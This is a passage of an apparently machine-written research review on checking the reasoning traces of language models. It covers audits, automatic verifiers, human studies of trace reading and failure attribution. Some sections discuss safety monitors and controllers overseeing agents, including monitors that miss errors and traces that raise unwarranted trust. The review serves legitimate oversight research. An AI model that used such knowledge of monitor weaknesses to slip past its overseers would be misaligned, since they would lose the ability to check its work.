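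The answer is still right, because the skipped rule would have added no points. If the patient's heart rate had been 110, skipping it would have produced a wrong score. Leng and colleagues give a similar example of a trace that reaches the right answer even though it skips one rule, uses the wrong measurement for another and doesn't check the units for a third. Training that rewards only correct answers would reinforce all three flaws.

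They wrote the audits by hand after studying training examples, and compared the accuracy of traces that failed and passed each one:

| Audit | Traces that fail | Accuracy if failed | Accuracy if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: evaluates every extracted rule | 14.0% | 21% | 47% |
| Rules: adds up the points correctly | 20.3% | 26% | 48% |
| Formulas: result is well formatted | 22.0% | 77% | 86% |
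| Formulas: arithmetic is exactly right | 49.0% | 84% | 83% |

The counting audit gives a useful warning but misses most wrong answers. The model got about 57% of the rule-based problems wrong overall, and 79% of those where its trace had the wrong number of steps. The same figures imply that the audit flags only about one in five wrong answers, along with about 7% of the right ones.

Some of the 26-point gap may come from harder problems, so it doesn't show that skipping a rule caused the wrong answers. A score with ten rules offers more chances to skip a rule than a score with three, but also more chances to misread the note.

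A trace can have the correct form and still contain errors. When Leng and colleagues prompted a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to use the same format, fewer than 2% of its traces failed the count, but only 31% of its answers were right. The model wrote all the required steps but made mistakes within them, such as evaluating a rule incorrectly. Leng and colleagues compare their audits to unit tests, which can all pass while the program has a fault that no test covers.

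### An error that doesn't matter

Half of the traces for formulas fail the arithmetic check, yet their answers are right as often as the others. Leng and colleagues call these failures "math errors", but a milder explanation appears in a footnote. The benchmark accepts an answer within a set distance of the correct one, whereas the audit requires the two sides of each calculation to be exactly equal.

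Suppose a trace calculates a body mass index as 70 ÷ 1.74² = 23.1. The exact value is 23.1206…, so the audit fails the trace, but the benchmark accepts the answer. Rounding could explain why failing the audit had no effect on accuracy, though the footnote doesn't establish that rounding caused every failure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the same pattern. 47% of its formula traces failed the check, but those traces were no less accurate.

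Adding up points is also arithmetic, and there failed checks were associated with a loss of 22 points. This is probably because a mistake in the sum usually changes the score by at least one, which is outside the benchmark's tolerance. Whether a failed check matters therefore depends on the task as well as the trace, and finding out requires comparing failures with outcomes. Without that comparison, a reader who saw "arithmetic check failed" beside half the traces would distrust many good answers.

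### Unusual sequences of steps

Writing audits by hand takes work for every new task. Leng and colleagues also tried a statistical version, called a typicality audit, which uses only the sequence of step names and not the steps' contents. A simple probability model learns which sequences are common in a collection of traces, without information about which answers were right, and then scores each trace by how probable its sequence is.

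On the rule-based problems, accuracy was 32% for the least typical third of traces and 57% for the most typical third. On formulas, it was 72% and 95%. The gap on the rule-based problems is about as large as the gaps for the hand-written audits. The gap on formulas is much larger than for the hand-written audits, where traces that failed were at most nine points less accurate than the rest. But long sequences tend to have low probability, so the method may partly be picking out problems with many rules. It also depends on typical traces being good. When Leng and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the rule-based problems, the more typical traces were less accurate, although that difference could be due to chance.

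They then used typicality to decide where to use extra computation. They kept the most typical third of answers and took more samples and a majority vote for the rest. With up to five samples per question, this scored 46.8%, compared with 45.3% for ordinary majority voting, and used 55% as many samples. But the researchers found no significant gain over a single answer, which scored 44.2%. They suspect that the audit finds problems the model can't solve however often it tries.

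*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also looks for structural patterns and reports that they can predict which steps are redundant.

### Correct arithmetic in the service of a wrong plan

Some errors leave no sign for such checks to find. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, gives the example of ducks that lay 16 eggs a day. Their owner eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at 2 dollars each, which earns 18 dollars. The model wrote:

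16 × 3 = 48; 48 − 3 = 45; 45 − 4 = 41; 2 × 41 = 82

Every equation is true. The mistake is multiplying the eggs by the number eaten, which no arithmetic check can detect.

To measure how common this is, Hegde used a program to check the equations in LLaMA-2-7B's solutions to grade-school problems. The program found no false equation in 67% of the wrong solutions. A detector that also considered whether the solution used the given numbers and calculated the requested quantity did only moderately well. It flagged 12% of the solutions that carried out a wrong plan correctly, a lower rate than the 18% it flagged among correct solutions. LLaMA-2-7B is very weak by 2026 standards, so these percentages may not hold for newer models. The limitation should still apply, because checking whether an equation is true doesn't test whether the plan is right.

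To address this, Hegde treats the solution as a small program and tests it on a changed question. If the eggs cost 5 dollars instead of 2, the procedure above gives 5 × 41 = 205, but the model answered 450 when given the changed question. The mismatch counts against the solution, and detecting it doesn't require knowing the correct answer, 45. The test rejected 81% of the solutions with a wrong plan or a misread question, but it also rejected 45.5% of the correct ones. A correct solution can fail if the model gets the changed question wrong, and this model got most questions wrong.

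Hegde also worked out when a flag is worth acting on. Let π be the share of flagged answers that really are wrong, R the share of those that a retry repairs, and D the share of flagged right answers that a retry spoils. Retrying raises accuracy only if πR is greater than (1 − π)D, which means

π > D / (R + D)

This restates the formula from the previous section. With that section's repair rate of 0.4 and damage rate of 0.2, the threshold is one third. Flags on the weaker reasoner's answers met this threshold, but flags on the stronger reasoner's answers did not.

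In Hegde's experiment, 88% of the first detector's flags were correct, but no retry policy improved accuracy significantly, because retries fixed only about 12% of wrong answers. Hegde estimates that perfect flags, with the same number of retries, would have corrected the answers to only 66 of the 1,319 questions. Better checking would have shown a reader more of the errors, but the system would still have returned most of the wrong answers.

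An automatic check can also judge the plan if it has a reference for what the reasoning must contain. *Not What You Meant* (2026) tests models on logic programs under several rules for interpreting negation, and its audit solves each program independently. Some problems require the model to notice that the program has no consistent solution of a certain kind, though simpler reasoning that missed this could reach the same answer. A Qwen model answered 23 of these problems correctly, but only one of its traces contained the required reasoning. Llama 3 answered 25 correctly, and none of its traces contained it. Nearly all of the correct answers from frontier models had proper support.

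### Where a program needs help

Labelled inputs and outputs let a program check how steps connect. Cohen and Cohen examined wrong answers by hand. In 78% of them, some step returned a wrong output. In the other 22%, each step seemed right for its inputs, but the model had combined the steps wrongly, most often by copying a value from the wrong place.

In the Cazorla example, if the lookup returns "soccer" but the comparison receives "rugby", a program can spot the mismatch by comparing the two fields. If the lookup itself returns "rugby", the fields agree, and finding the error requires knowing that Cazorla plays soccer.

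*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) divides the checking between a program and a language model. First, a language model translates an ordinary chain of thought into labelled steps. The program then repeats the calculations, confirms that each step relies only on earlier ones, and tests any constraint it can execute, such as "the robot never enters this cell". A language model judges the remaining steps one at a time. If either check finds a fault, the original model receives the step number and an explanation, then tries again.

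The translation could hide errors. A translator given a faulty solution might omit the constraint that the solution violates. To guard against this, a separate call extracts the facts and constraints from the problem alone, before the translator receives the solution.

The table shows accuracy when every part of the system uses the same Qwen model. The comparison method, Chain-of-Verification, has the model write and answer its own checking questions.

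| Accuracy (%) | No checking | Chain-of-Verification | VeryTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot planning | 60.3 | 70.0 | 89.3 |
| AIME 2025 mathematics | 83.3 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| Family relationships in stories | 36.0 | 70.3 | 70.0 |

VeryTrace had a large advantage in planning, where a program can follow the robot's position and test each move, but none on family relationships, which depend almost entirely on what sentences mean. Zhong and colleagues suggest the same explanation, that mechanical checks can test less when the reasoning is purely verbal. On the AIME set, VeryTrace led the other method by one problem out of 30.

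The labelled version is another model's interpretation of the reasoning. If it shows an error at step 7, the reader still has to check the original text to make sure the conversion didn't introduce the error.

### Inputs that the label leaves out

The inputs listed for a step may not be all the information the model used. Cohen and Cohen tested this in the sports task by removing one of the two sports from the inputs to the step that decides whether they match. Accuracy didn't fall. The model could still see the missing sport earlier in its text and evidently used it.

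The researchers then ran the altered step separately, so that it actually had only one input, and pasted its output back into the log. This output matched the original just 57% of the time. The final answers were still about as accurate as before, because the model often added a comparison step later and got it right.

With the normal labels, most steps passed a similar test. Of 25 steps from 12 language tasks, three significantly changed the rest of the log when run on only their stated inputs, and one of those changes may have been an artefact of the method. So the labels were usually a fair description of what a step needed. But a format checker can't detect the exceptions, and finding them required running the model again. A later section covers the separate question of whether the written steps produced the answer at all.

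### Marking each change of answer

A model can also reason in ordinary prose and label only the points where its answer changes. In *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained models with 8 and 9 billion parameters to do this. In the pens example, such a model would mark 38 when it first reached that answer and 28 when it revised it. A reader could then find the change without searching for a "hmm".

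To make the training data, Cui and colleagues took existing chains of thought and cut each one off after every paragraph. At each cut, they added a sentence saying that time was up and recorded the model's response as its working answer. They then inserted the working answers into the original text, but only where they differed from the previous one. One cue introduces each answer, and another after it indicates whether the model will continue or stop. The models learned the format by imitating these texts.

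Neither model got worse after the training in any of the three settings tested, and the Qwen model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 62.5% to 69.2%.

Cui and colleagues first tried easier ways of obtaining the cues, prompting and reinforcement learning, but these failed because the models fixated on any answer that already appeared in their reasoning. They later gave an untrained model 100 partial traces that already contained the reasoning leading from a first answer to a second. The model went back to the first answer 73% of the time. With imitation, performance was poor early in training, then good, then poor again. An early answer in the text can evidently disturb the reasoning after it, so adding marks can do harm.

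The researchers trained a small monitor to stop the reasoning once further text would be wasted, either because the model had its final answer or because it was never going to find the right one. One version saw only the sequence of marked answers and the number of lines between them, and it learned to cut up to half of the wasted text on AIME problems. A version that could also read the reasoning mostly learned to predict when the model was about to stop anyway, and was worse at recognising hopeless attempts.

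### How much of the safety gain comes from the marks?

Cui and colleagues tried two kinds of monitor in a safety test set in a grid world, where an agent collects objects under a rule to avoid a hazard such as lava or water. If the agent breaks the rule too often, the attempt fails.

One monitor was a language model trained to classify stretches of reasoning as leading to a safe or an unsafe action. At the last checkpoint, its F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are right with the share of cases detected, was 60% on marked traces and 48% on plain ones. The marks seem to help, but the scores come from a single run and varied widely during training, from 12% to 66% on marked traces. Before training, the monitor scored 58% on marked traces and 39% on plain ones, so training on ten million tokens added only two percentage points on marked traces. The researchers conclude that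 neither version is reliable enough to use.

The other monitor, a rule built from the results of actions in earlier runs, had an F1 score of 99.5%. It reads each marked action as the agent considers it and stores the latest safe one. If the agent finally chooses an unsafe action, the system substitutes the stored one, or does nothing if there is none.

| Qwen3-8B in the grid world | Success | Average reward |
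|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46% | 4.86 |
| With marks | 46% | 4.64 |
| With marks and the rule | 96% | 3.99 |

Adding a nearly perfect rule that could override the agent's choice made the agent safer, but the marks alone did not. The marks supplied alternatives, since in more than 80% of the cases where the reasoning ended in an unsafe action, the agent had marked a safe one earlier.

The experiment doesn't show how many of the 50 points depend on those alternatives, because Cui and colleagues report no run in which the rule judged the final action of an unmarked agent and told it to wait or try again. The safer agent also collected less reward on average, perhaps because it sometimes stood still or took a longer route. The test set has only 30 scenarios.

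The rule is this accurate because the world is a small grid, where a program can check whether a move is safe. In medicine or law, nobody has a rule that classifies proposed actions with 99.5% accuracy, so a system would have to rely on something like the weaker monitor. The result is still encouraging for tasks with firm rules, because the marks let a program apply those rules before the model commits to an action.

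### A record that outlives the answer

Each of the traces so far covers a single problem, but an agent that works for weeks may act on a conclusion long after the reasoning behind it has disappeared. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a standard record for preserving that reasoning, with fields for the claim, its type, the evidence, objections, failed checks, missing evidence and the verdict. Its central rule is "no durable state change without a record", so an agent can't store a memory or approve a plan until a record with a verdict exists. Nobody can edit a stored record, so corrections are new versions linked to the old one.

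Their main example is an imaginary flood rescue. A planner proposes sending a boat through a northern channel, and a forecasting model predicts success with a value of 0.92. But the forecast has a support score of only 0.28, because conditions are unlike those the model covers. The record therefore gets the verdict "defer" and lists a current view of the channel as missing. A drone then finds debris there. A new version of the record rejects the northern route, and a separate record supports sending the boat by a longer southern one. An investigator could later see why the first plan looked good, why the system held it back and what changed.

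The form also separates the verdict on a claim from the decision about what to do. The verdict "defer" is part of the record. A program reads the record, decides to hold the boat, and adds that action to the record. This resembles the division between monitor and controller, and would help a reader in the same way if the boat had left despite the warning.

TRACE has had no empirical test. Chang and Chang state that they invented the numbers in the flood example and that their contribution is the design. They specify results that would count against it. In the main planned experiment, two identical agents would work through the same tasks for several weeks, but only one would have to write a record before storing anything. Unless that agent makes fewer errors and repeats fewer of them, they would regard the scheme as "an archive, not an instrument". They would also give up their eight-stage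 procedure for writing records if a single model call did as well at a similar cost.

They acknowledge that the automatic checks "verify field consistency, not field truth". A program can hold the boat because the support field contains 0.28, but if a language model had entered 0.82 by mistake, the record would have passed the same check.

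## Can readers find what went wrong?

A trace that passes automatic checks may still do little to help a person decide whether to believe an answer. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading a trace helps. They had 559 people solve ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, with help from a chatbot. One group saw only the chatbot's answer, and another saw the answer with a short summary of the reasoning. A third group saw the full trace first and had to press a button to reveal the answer. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and expected both the summary and the full trace to improve scores.

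They chose problems on which the chatbot got five out of ten right, so someone who always copied its answer would have scored 5.

| Average per participant | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participant's own estimate of that score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Confidence in each answer, out of 100 | 80.7 | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| Extra confidence when the answer was right | 6.5 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
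| Trust in the chatbot, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

People who read full traces solved only about half a problem more than they would have by copying, yet they thought they had done as well as everyone else. In all three groups, confidence was only slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and people's estimates of their scores barely correlated with their actual scores. Both kinds of trace increased trust in the chatbot.

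The full-trace group used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, because GPT-5 doesn't reveal its full reasoning. The two models were equally accurate on the ten problems, but the group's lower score may partly reflect how gpt-oss-20b writes. The other two groups both used GPT-5, so the finding that summaries increase trust without improving scores is more reliable.

Many participants also didn't use the trace to check anything. In the full-trace group, 35% described the chatbot as their main source of answers, and only 21% worked out their own answer and compared it with the chatbot's reasoning. Another 10% found the trace a burden, including one who asked the chatbot to "dumb it down".

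*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which people judged whether an AI's answer was correct. They accepted 64.5% of answers when they saw a reasoning trace and 57.3% when they saw only the solution. Of the answers they accepted, 41.9% were wrong with the trace and 47.3% without it. Multiplying these figures shows that people accepted a wrong answer in about 27% of all cases, with or without the trace. The trace made them more willing to accept right answers, but it didn't help them reject wrong ones. Accepted answers were least often wrong when the explanation gave both the merits and the demerits of an answer, which is encouraging for traces that include criticism.

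### Does structure make errors easier to find?

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) kept the reasoning the same and changed only how it appeared on screen. Their 125 participants each checked ten solutions to grade-school problems, drawn from a set in which nine out of ten had a planted error. The detection rate was 73.5% for plain text, 80.6% when the screen showed one highlighted step at a time, 82.5% when the steps looked like computer code, and 85.6% when they formed a graph. Participants took 58 seconds per solution with the graph and 65 with plain text.

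So structure can help when the content stays the same. But the three new layouts also summarised the facts in the problem and gave each quantity its own colour, which may account for some of the gain.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, changed the reasoning itself. They had GPT-5 solve the same problems in six formats, planted errors in some of the solutions, and showed them to 50 people. The table gives the results for an ordinary chain of thought and the three formats with the most explicit structure:

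| Format | Preferred overall | Found the faulty step | False alarms on correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of subproblems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

The ordinary chain of thought was best on both measures of checking. Each participant judged only one trace per format in this part of the study, so the differences in false alarms may reflect the answers of only a few people. The traces also averaged fewer than four steps, so the result may not hold for long ones.

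People may be poor judges of which format helps them find errors. Participants most often said that the series of subproblems made errors easiest to locate, although it produced the most false alarms. This matters for claims about systems with a monitor. *Think²* (2026), for example, reports that human evaluators consistently preferred traces organised into planning, monitoring and evaluation, and found them more trustworthy, but this doesn't show whether the format helped or hindered them in finding errors.

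### Self-corrections and branches

Raw traces from reasoning models are much harder to read than the short ones in these experiments. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated DeepSeek-R1's traces the least comprehensible of several kinds and the most demanding to read. Yet training on them improved other models the most.

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan et al., 2026) reports a survey of nine experienced users on what makes these traces difficult. The users read a trace containing errors and tried to understand it, find the faulty steps and explain them. Four had trouble connecting premises to conclusions where the text corrected itself, branched or went back to revise something. Several found the trace too long or wanted a summary. The users also searched for errors in different ways. One began by asking whether the plan was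 reasonable, while another looked for repetitive passages as a sign of trouble.

The researchers then built a diagnostic tool called ReasonDiag. It splits a trace into sentences and uses a language model to label each one's function, such as planning, computing or checking. The model also identifies which earlier sentences each claim depends on. ReasonDiag checks factual claims against web searches and translates logical steps into formulas that a solver can test. The reader sees a diagram in which red arcs run forward from each suspected error to the steps that rely on it, and grey arcs run backward from expressions of doubt to the steps being reconsidered. The original text stays available beside the diagram.

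In one session, a mathematics student used the tool on a trace of 97 steps. She clicked on the final answer, followed the red links back and found where the error began. In a subtraction, the model had borrowed one from the thousands digit without reducing that digit. In another trace, about baseball statistics, a participant noticed that the model first gave a figure with the words "I'm not sure" and later treated it as a fact without any new evidence.

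However, readers need to check the tool's flags. On 13 traces that people had labelled sentence by sentence, it found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of its flags were correct. A reader would therefore have to dismiss about two false flags for every true one. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found fewer errors (66%), but more of its flags were correct (43%). Chen and colleagues favoured finding more errors over avoiding false flags, because a missed error leaves the reader searching the whole text.

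Sixteen people then tried ReasonDiag in sessions of about 50 minutes. After watching a demonstration and exploring the tool freely, they diagnosed two traces and rated the tool on a seven-point scale. They gave it 6.25 for locating faulty steps and 6.00 for judging whether the reasoning was correct. The lowest rating, 5.44, was for the clarity of the arcs that show how errors spread. One participant complained that with many crossing lines it was "impossible to tell which node connects to which".

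Chen and colleagues conclude that the tool helps users more than plain text does. But no group in the study did the same tasks with plain text, and the evidence is mostly ratings and comments. High ratings are weak evidence that people found more errors, given how far preference and performance diverged in the experiment by Lim and colleagues.

The survey supports part of the case for separate roles. An action-critique-correction trace records each objection and restart as it happens, whereas ReasonDiag has to infer afterwards where the model expressed doubt and what it went back to change. But the reasoner's text within a single attempt can also be long and full of reversals, and the role labels don't organise that text.

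### Adding structure to a finished trace

*REASONINGLENS* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents another tool that organises a trace after the model has written it. The tool cuts the text at words such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively". A language model then groups the pieces into blocks and labels each as breaking down the problem, reasoning, an intermediate answer, a check or the final answer. Links between blocks show whether the model was moving forward, checking something or backtracking. The reader can open a block to see its smaller steps. A separate component looks for errors.

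These labels are useful only if they describe the trace correctly. To test them, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues built a set of 130 traces with reference labels. GPT-5.4 drafted the reference labels, then people reviewed them and discarded any trace whose labels they couldn't defend. The paper at one point calls the traces "human-annotated", but the reviewers approved a model's labels rather than writing their own. There are often several reasonable ways to divide a trace, and the paper doesn't report how often two people would have chosen the same one.

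Five models then did the labelling within the tool. On average, they gave the same label as the reference to 75% of the blocks that overlapped substantially with a reference block. Blocks with no such counterpart didn't count against the model. A separate measure of how closely the whole diagram matched the reference averaged about 70%. A reader who relied on the diagram would meet a questionable label fairly often.

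GPT-5.4 planted the errors by rewriting passages in traces that had seemed free of mistakes, and people again reviewed the results. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found 80% of the planted errors but only 48% of the logical ones. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues did not test the tool with users.

Their printed example also shows that finding an error in a trace is different from finding out why an answer is wrong. The problem asks for the probability that three random points on a circle form an acute triangle. In one planted error, the trace gives the integral of x from 0 to 1/2 as 1/4 instead of 1/8. In the other, it misstates a formula and gets a probability of 5/8. The trace still ends with the correct answer, 1/4.

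### Naming the agent and the step

When several agents work on a problem, a reader may also want to know which of them caused a failure. An agent here is a language model with its own instructions and often its own tools, so a reasoner, a monitor and a controller would each count as one. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark for identifying the agent responsible. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems trying to answer real-world questions, often by searching the web.

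Their definition of a decisive error is a thought experiment. Take a failed run τ, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the mistaken action of agent i at step t with a correct one, keep everything before it, and adjust the later steps to follow correctly from the change. Call the new run τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾. The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0

A run can contain several decisive mistakes. In that case, Who&When assigns the failure to the earliest.

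Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the failures, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Often several agents had made mistakes, and the experts had to decide which mistake was the most serious. Zhang, Yin and colleagues admit that this judgement can be subjective.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o to name the responsible agent and the decisive step. They gave it the whole log at once, one step at a time, or half at a time in a binary search. The table averages their published results over two kinds of system, with and without access to the correct answer.

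| Accuracy (%) | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6 | 11.6 |
| Whole log at once | 53.5 | 8.7 |
| Binary search | 40.5 | 13.6 |
| One step at a time | 32.1 | 14.2 |

Given the whole log, GPT-4o named the right agent in just over half the cases, but it found the right step less often than random guessing would have. When it read the log one step at a time, its step accuracy was only slightly above chance. In the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy fell to almost zero with every method. Across many failures of one hand-built system, however, all three methods correctly identified the agent most often responsible, so they could help a developer decide where to start even though they were unreliable on any single run.

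Accuracy in naming the agent and accuracy in finding the step need separate attention. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a guess can be wrong about the step and still right about the agent, because the same agent may act many times. With only three roles, naming the agent would be easier still, since a random guess would be right a third of the time.

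### What newer benchmarks changed

GPT-4o is an old model, and the best models of late 2026 would probably do considerably better. The size of the improvement is unclear, partly because the newer benchmarks use different runs and labels, so their scores can't be compared with the 14.2%. Researchers still treat the problem as unsolved. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (August 2026) calls the original step accuracy "miserable", and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (October 2026) still describes language models as potentially unreliable judges of long runs.

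Later work has mostly improved the evidence and the labels. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduced a benchmark that gives the judge each agent's inputs as well as its outputs. According to *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), these fuller traces improved results by up to 76.5%. This supports keeping detailed logs like MC²'s.

Who&When Pro avoids the experts' uncertainty by creating failures on purpose. Its developers inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed, which gave them 12,326 failures with a known cause (*ReCast*, 2026). This makes the labels much more reliable, but natural failures can be messier than an error inserted into a run that was going well. *CatchBench* (2026) notes that a run may contain other poor steps besides the one marked as decisive. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) instead marks every step that contributed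 to a failure, with ambiguous cases settled by discussion. This approach seems better suited to systems with a monitor, because their failures usually involve more than one role.

### Three mistakes in one run

Suppose the controller in the pens problem from the start of the report has instructions to accept an answer only if the monitor has checked every step.

| Role | Message | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
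| Reasoner | 6 × 4 = 24; 24 × 3 = 62; 100 − 62 = 38 | The second product should be 72 |
| Monitor | Step 1 is correct. Step 3 follows from step 2. No error found | It didn't check step 2 |
| Controller | Accept 38 | It accepted an incomplete check |

The labels show who wrote each message, and a program could easily find the false multiplication. But correcting any one of the three mistakes could have led to the right answer. If the reasoner had written 72, the answer would have been 28. If the monitor had checked step 2, it could have reported the error, and the controller could have ordered a correction. If the controller had noticed the gap in the report, it could have asked for another attempt.

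All three mistakes are therefore decisive by the definition in Who&When, and the benchmark's rule attributes the failure to the reasoner because its mistake came first. In a three-role system, that rule will attribute nearly every wrong final answer to the reasoner, since the reasoner always acts before the monitor. The main exceptions are runs in which a false alarm or a bad patch replaces a right answer. But the monitor is there because the reasoner sometimes makes mistakes, so a developer who always blamed the reasoner would never learn that the monitor was failing. MC²'s quality tags wouldn't help either, since this monitor would get a good rating.

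Which role a reader should blame depends partly on what they want to do with the diagnosis. The multiplication is the right place to point when explaining where 38 came from, but a reader deciding what to repair needs to know which change would prevent the most failures over many runs. If the monitor regularly skips steps, repairing it might let it catch hundreds of different mistakes, whereas correcting this multiplication would fix only one answer.

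Replaying the run can give better evidence than the labels alone. A developer could replace the monitor's report with a correct one, run the controller and any further attempts 20 times, since a language model may respond differently each time, and count how often the final answer became 28. If it did so in only five of the 20 runs, a better monitor would help less than a reader might expect from the trace. *TelemetrySuffBench* describes REFLECT, an existing method that tests suspected causes by patching a run and replaying it.

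### The comparison nobody seems to have made

No study appears to have shown people action-critique-correction traces and ordinary chains of thought for the same problems. Lim and colleagues came closest. They considered Self-Refine and Reflexion, but neither was among the six formats they tested. Zhou and colleagues compared layouts of a single solution, with no critique or second attempt to read.

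A good test would need at least three groups of readers. One would read the labelled trace of a three-role system. Another would read the same words as continuous text without the labels, to isolate the effect of the labels. A third would read a chain of thought that the same model wrote in a single stream, since this is the alternative a developer would use. All the traces for a problem should reach the same answer, so that no group has an easier judgement to make. The errors should be the model's own, because planted errors can be easier to notice. Some answers should be right, so that the researchers can count false alarms.

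Readers would say whether the answer is right, mark the first faulty step and name the role they would repair. The researchers could compare the role each reader names with the results of replaying that run. They should also record how long readers take, because a trace with several attempts and critiques may simply be longer.

The results would have to be split by whether the monitor was right. Readers should do well when it has correctly reported an error, because the trace shows them where to look. Their task is harder when the monitor has missed the error or objected to a correct step. A "No error found" label might make them less likely to check for themselves. In the study by Fernandes and colleagues, traces similarly increased trust without improving performance. If the labelled trace helped only when the monitor was right, a plain list of the monitor's objections might serve readers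 almost as well.

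## Does the written critique explain the change of answer?

When a trace shows a wrong answer, an objection and then a right answer, the order is only weak evidence that the objection caused the correction. The model may have been about to change its answer anyway, or the second attempt may have succeeded by luck. The single run in MC²'s geometry example does not show which of these explanations is correct.

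Much of the evidence on this question comes from reasoning models that criticise their own work within one chain of thought.

### Reflection within one chain of thought

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, analysed 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. The models ranged from 7 to 685 billion parameters. In each solution, a language model marked every line that arrived at a possible answer. People who checked 100 of the solutions agreed with 94% of the marks. The researchers call the text between one possible answer and the next a reflection, and they compared the answers before and after each one.

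In more than 90% of reflections, the model reached the same answer again. Reflections that corrected a wrong answer usually made up less than 2% of the total. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The 2% figure understates how often models correct themselves, because one solution can contain many reflections and needs only one of them to fix the answer. In addition, many first answers were already right, so there was nothing to correct. The gain in accuracy is a fairer measure, and it is small but real. Still, a passage that reads like self-criticism usually doesn't change the answer, so a reader can't take a "wait" as a sign that the model corrected something.

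Kang and colleagues also tested what models learn from reflections. They trained two models on solutions cut off after the first, second and so on up to the sixth appearance of an answer, keeping the total amount of text equal. Accuracy was 4.05 points higher after training on the longest versions than after training on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and later corrections for only 0.3. The models apparently learned from the reflections to solve problems rather than to correct mistakes.

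A change of method might matter more than a repeated answer. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) looked for places where a model switches from one approach to another. They trained small Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles, and had GPT-4o label more than a million traces from different stages of training. About 6.3% of the traces contained such a switch, and those traces were usually less accurate than the others. Models probably switch more often on harder problems, so the lower accuracy doesn't show that switching does harm. But the result gives little support to the idea that a "wait" in the trace marks a moment of insight.

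Prompted reconsideration worked better. After a model had answered, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro queried it again with the cue "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with smaller gains on the other two tasks. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because they did not retry only the wrong answers, and a fresh set of attempts should on average score the same as the first. Yet the cue does not identify any error. If they had used a detailed critique instead, a reader would probably have credited the critique with the improvement.

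More thorough reflection may help too. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, sorted 277,534 reasoning steps into 17 kinds, which distinguish simple checks, explanations of why an error occurred, and changes of strategy. People labelled 9,841 steps and a language model labelled the rest. After giving an answer, the models mostly wrote simple checks, which rarely led to a substantial revision. The researchers then prompted models to reflect more fully in 62 cases where they had failed to correct themselves, and the models corrected 43 (69%). This is promising, but some failures disappear on any second attempt, so the richer prompt can't be credited with all 43.

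The models in these three studies are fairly old. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven newer ones on 400 rebus puzzles, in which the form and arrangement of characters or pictures stand for a word or phrase. The models often noticed that a clue conflicted with their answer but then made no effective revision, which Nelson and Narens would have called monitoring without control. Depending on the model, this happened in 33% to 67% of the traces where it noticed a conflict. The models also failed to adopt between 8% and 60% of the better interpretations they found.

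Self-correction helped some of these models more than one would expect from Kang and colleagues. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 23% of its wrong first answers, and its accuracy rose from 50.0% on the first answers in its traces to 58.4% on the last. The comparison is limited because language models did much of the labelling and some companies show little of the reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol's visible traces averaged 105 characters per puzzle, which is hardly enough to record how it reached an answer.

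### Does the text show the computation?

A trace could accurately describe an error and its correction without showing how the model arrived at the new answer. Puduppully and colleagues, whose synthetic word problems appeared at the start of the report, measured how closely correct answers and valid traces go together, but that measurement can't settle whether a trace explains the new answer.

The models had 124 million parameters and were trained on problems that need up to 15 operations, then tested on problems that need up to 23. For every trace, a program checked whether the model defined each quantity before using it, used exactly the right quantities in each step, did the arithmetic correctly, and ended with the quantity in the question. The program doesn't check which operation a step uses, so a trace that adds where it should multiply can pass.

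At 15 operations, nearly every right answer came with a valid trace. The share of right answers with invalid traces grew as problems became harder than those in training, reaching the 31.6% reported earlier at 23 operations. If the same happens in larger models, traces will be least reliable on unfamiliar problems, where readers most need them.

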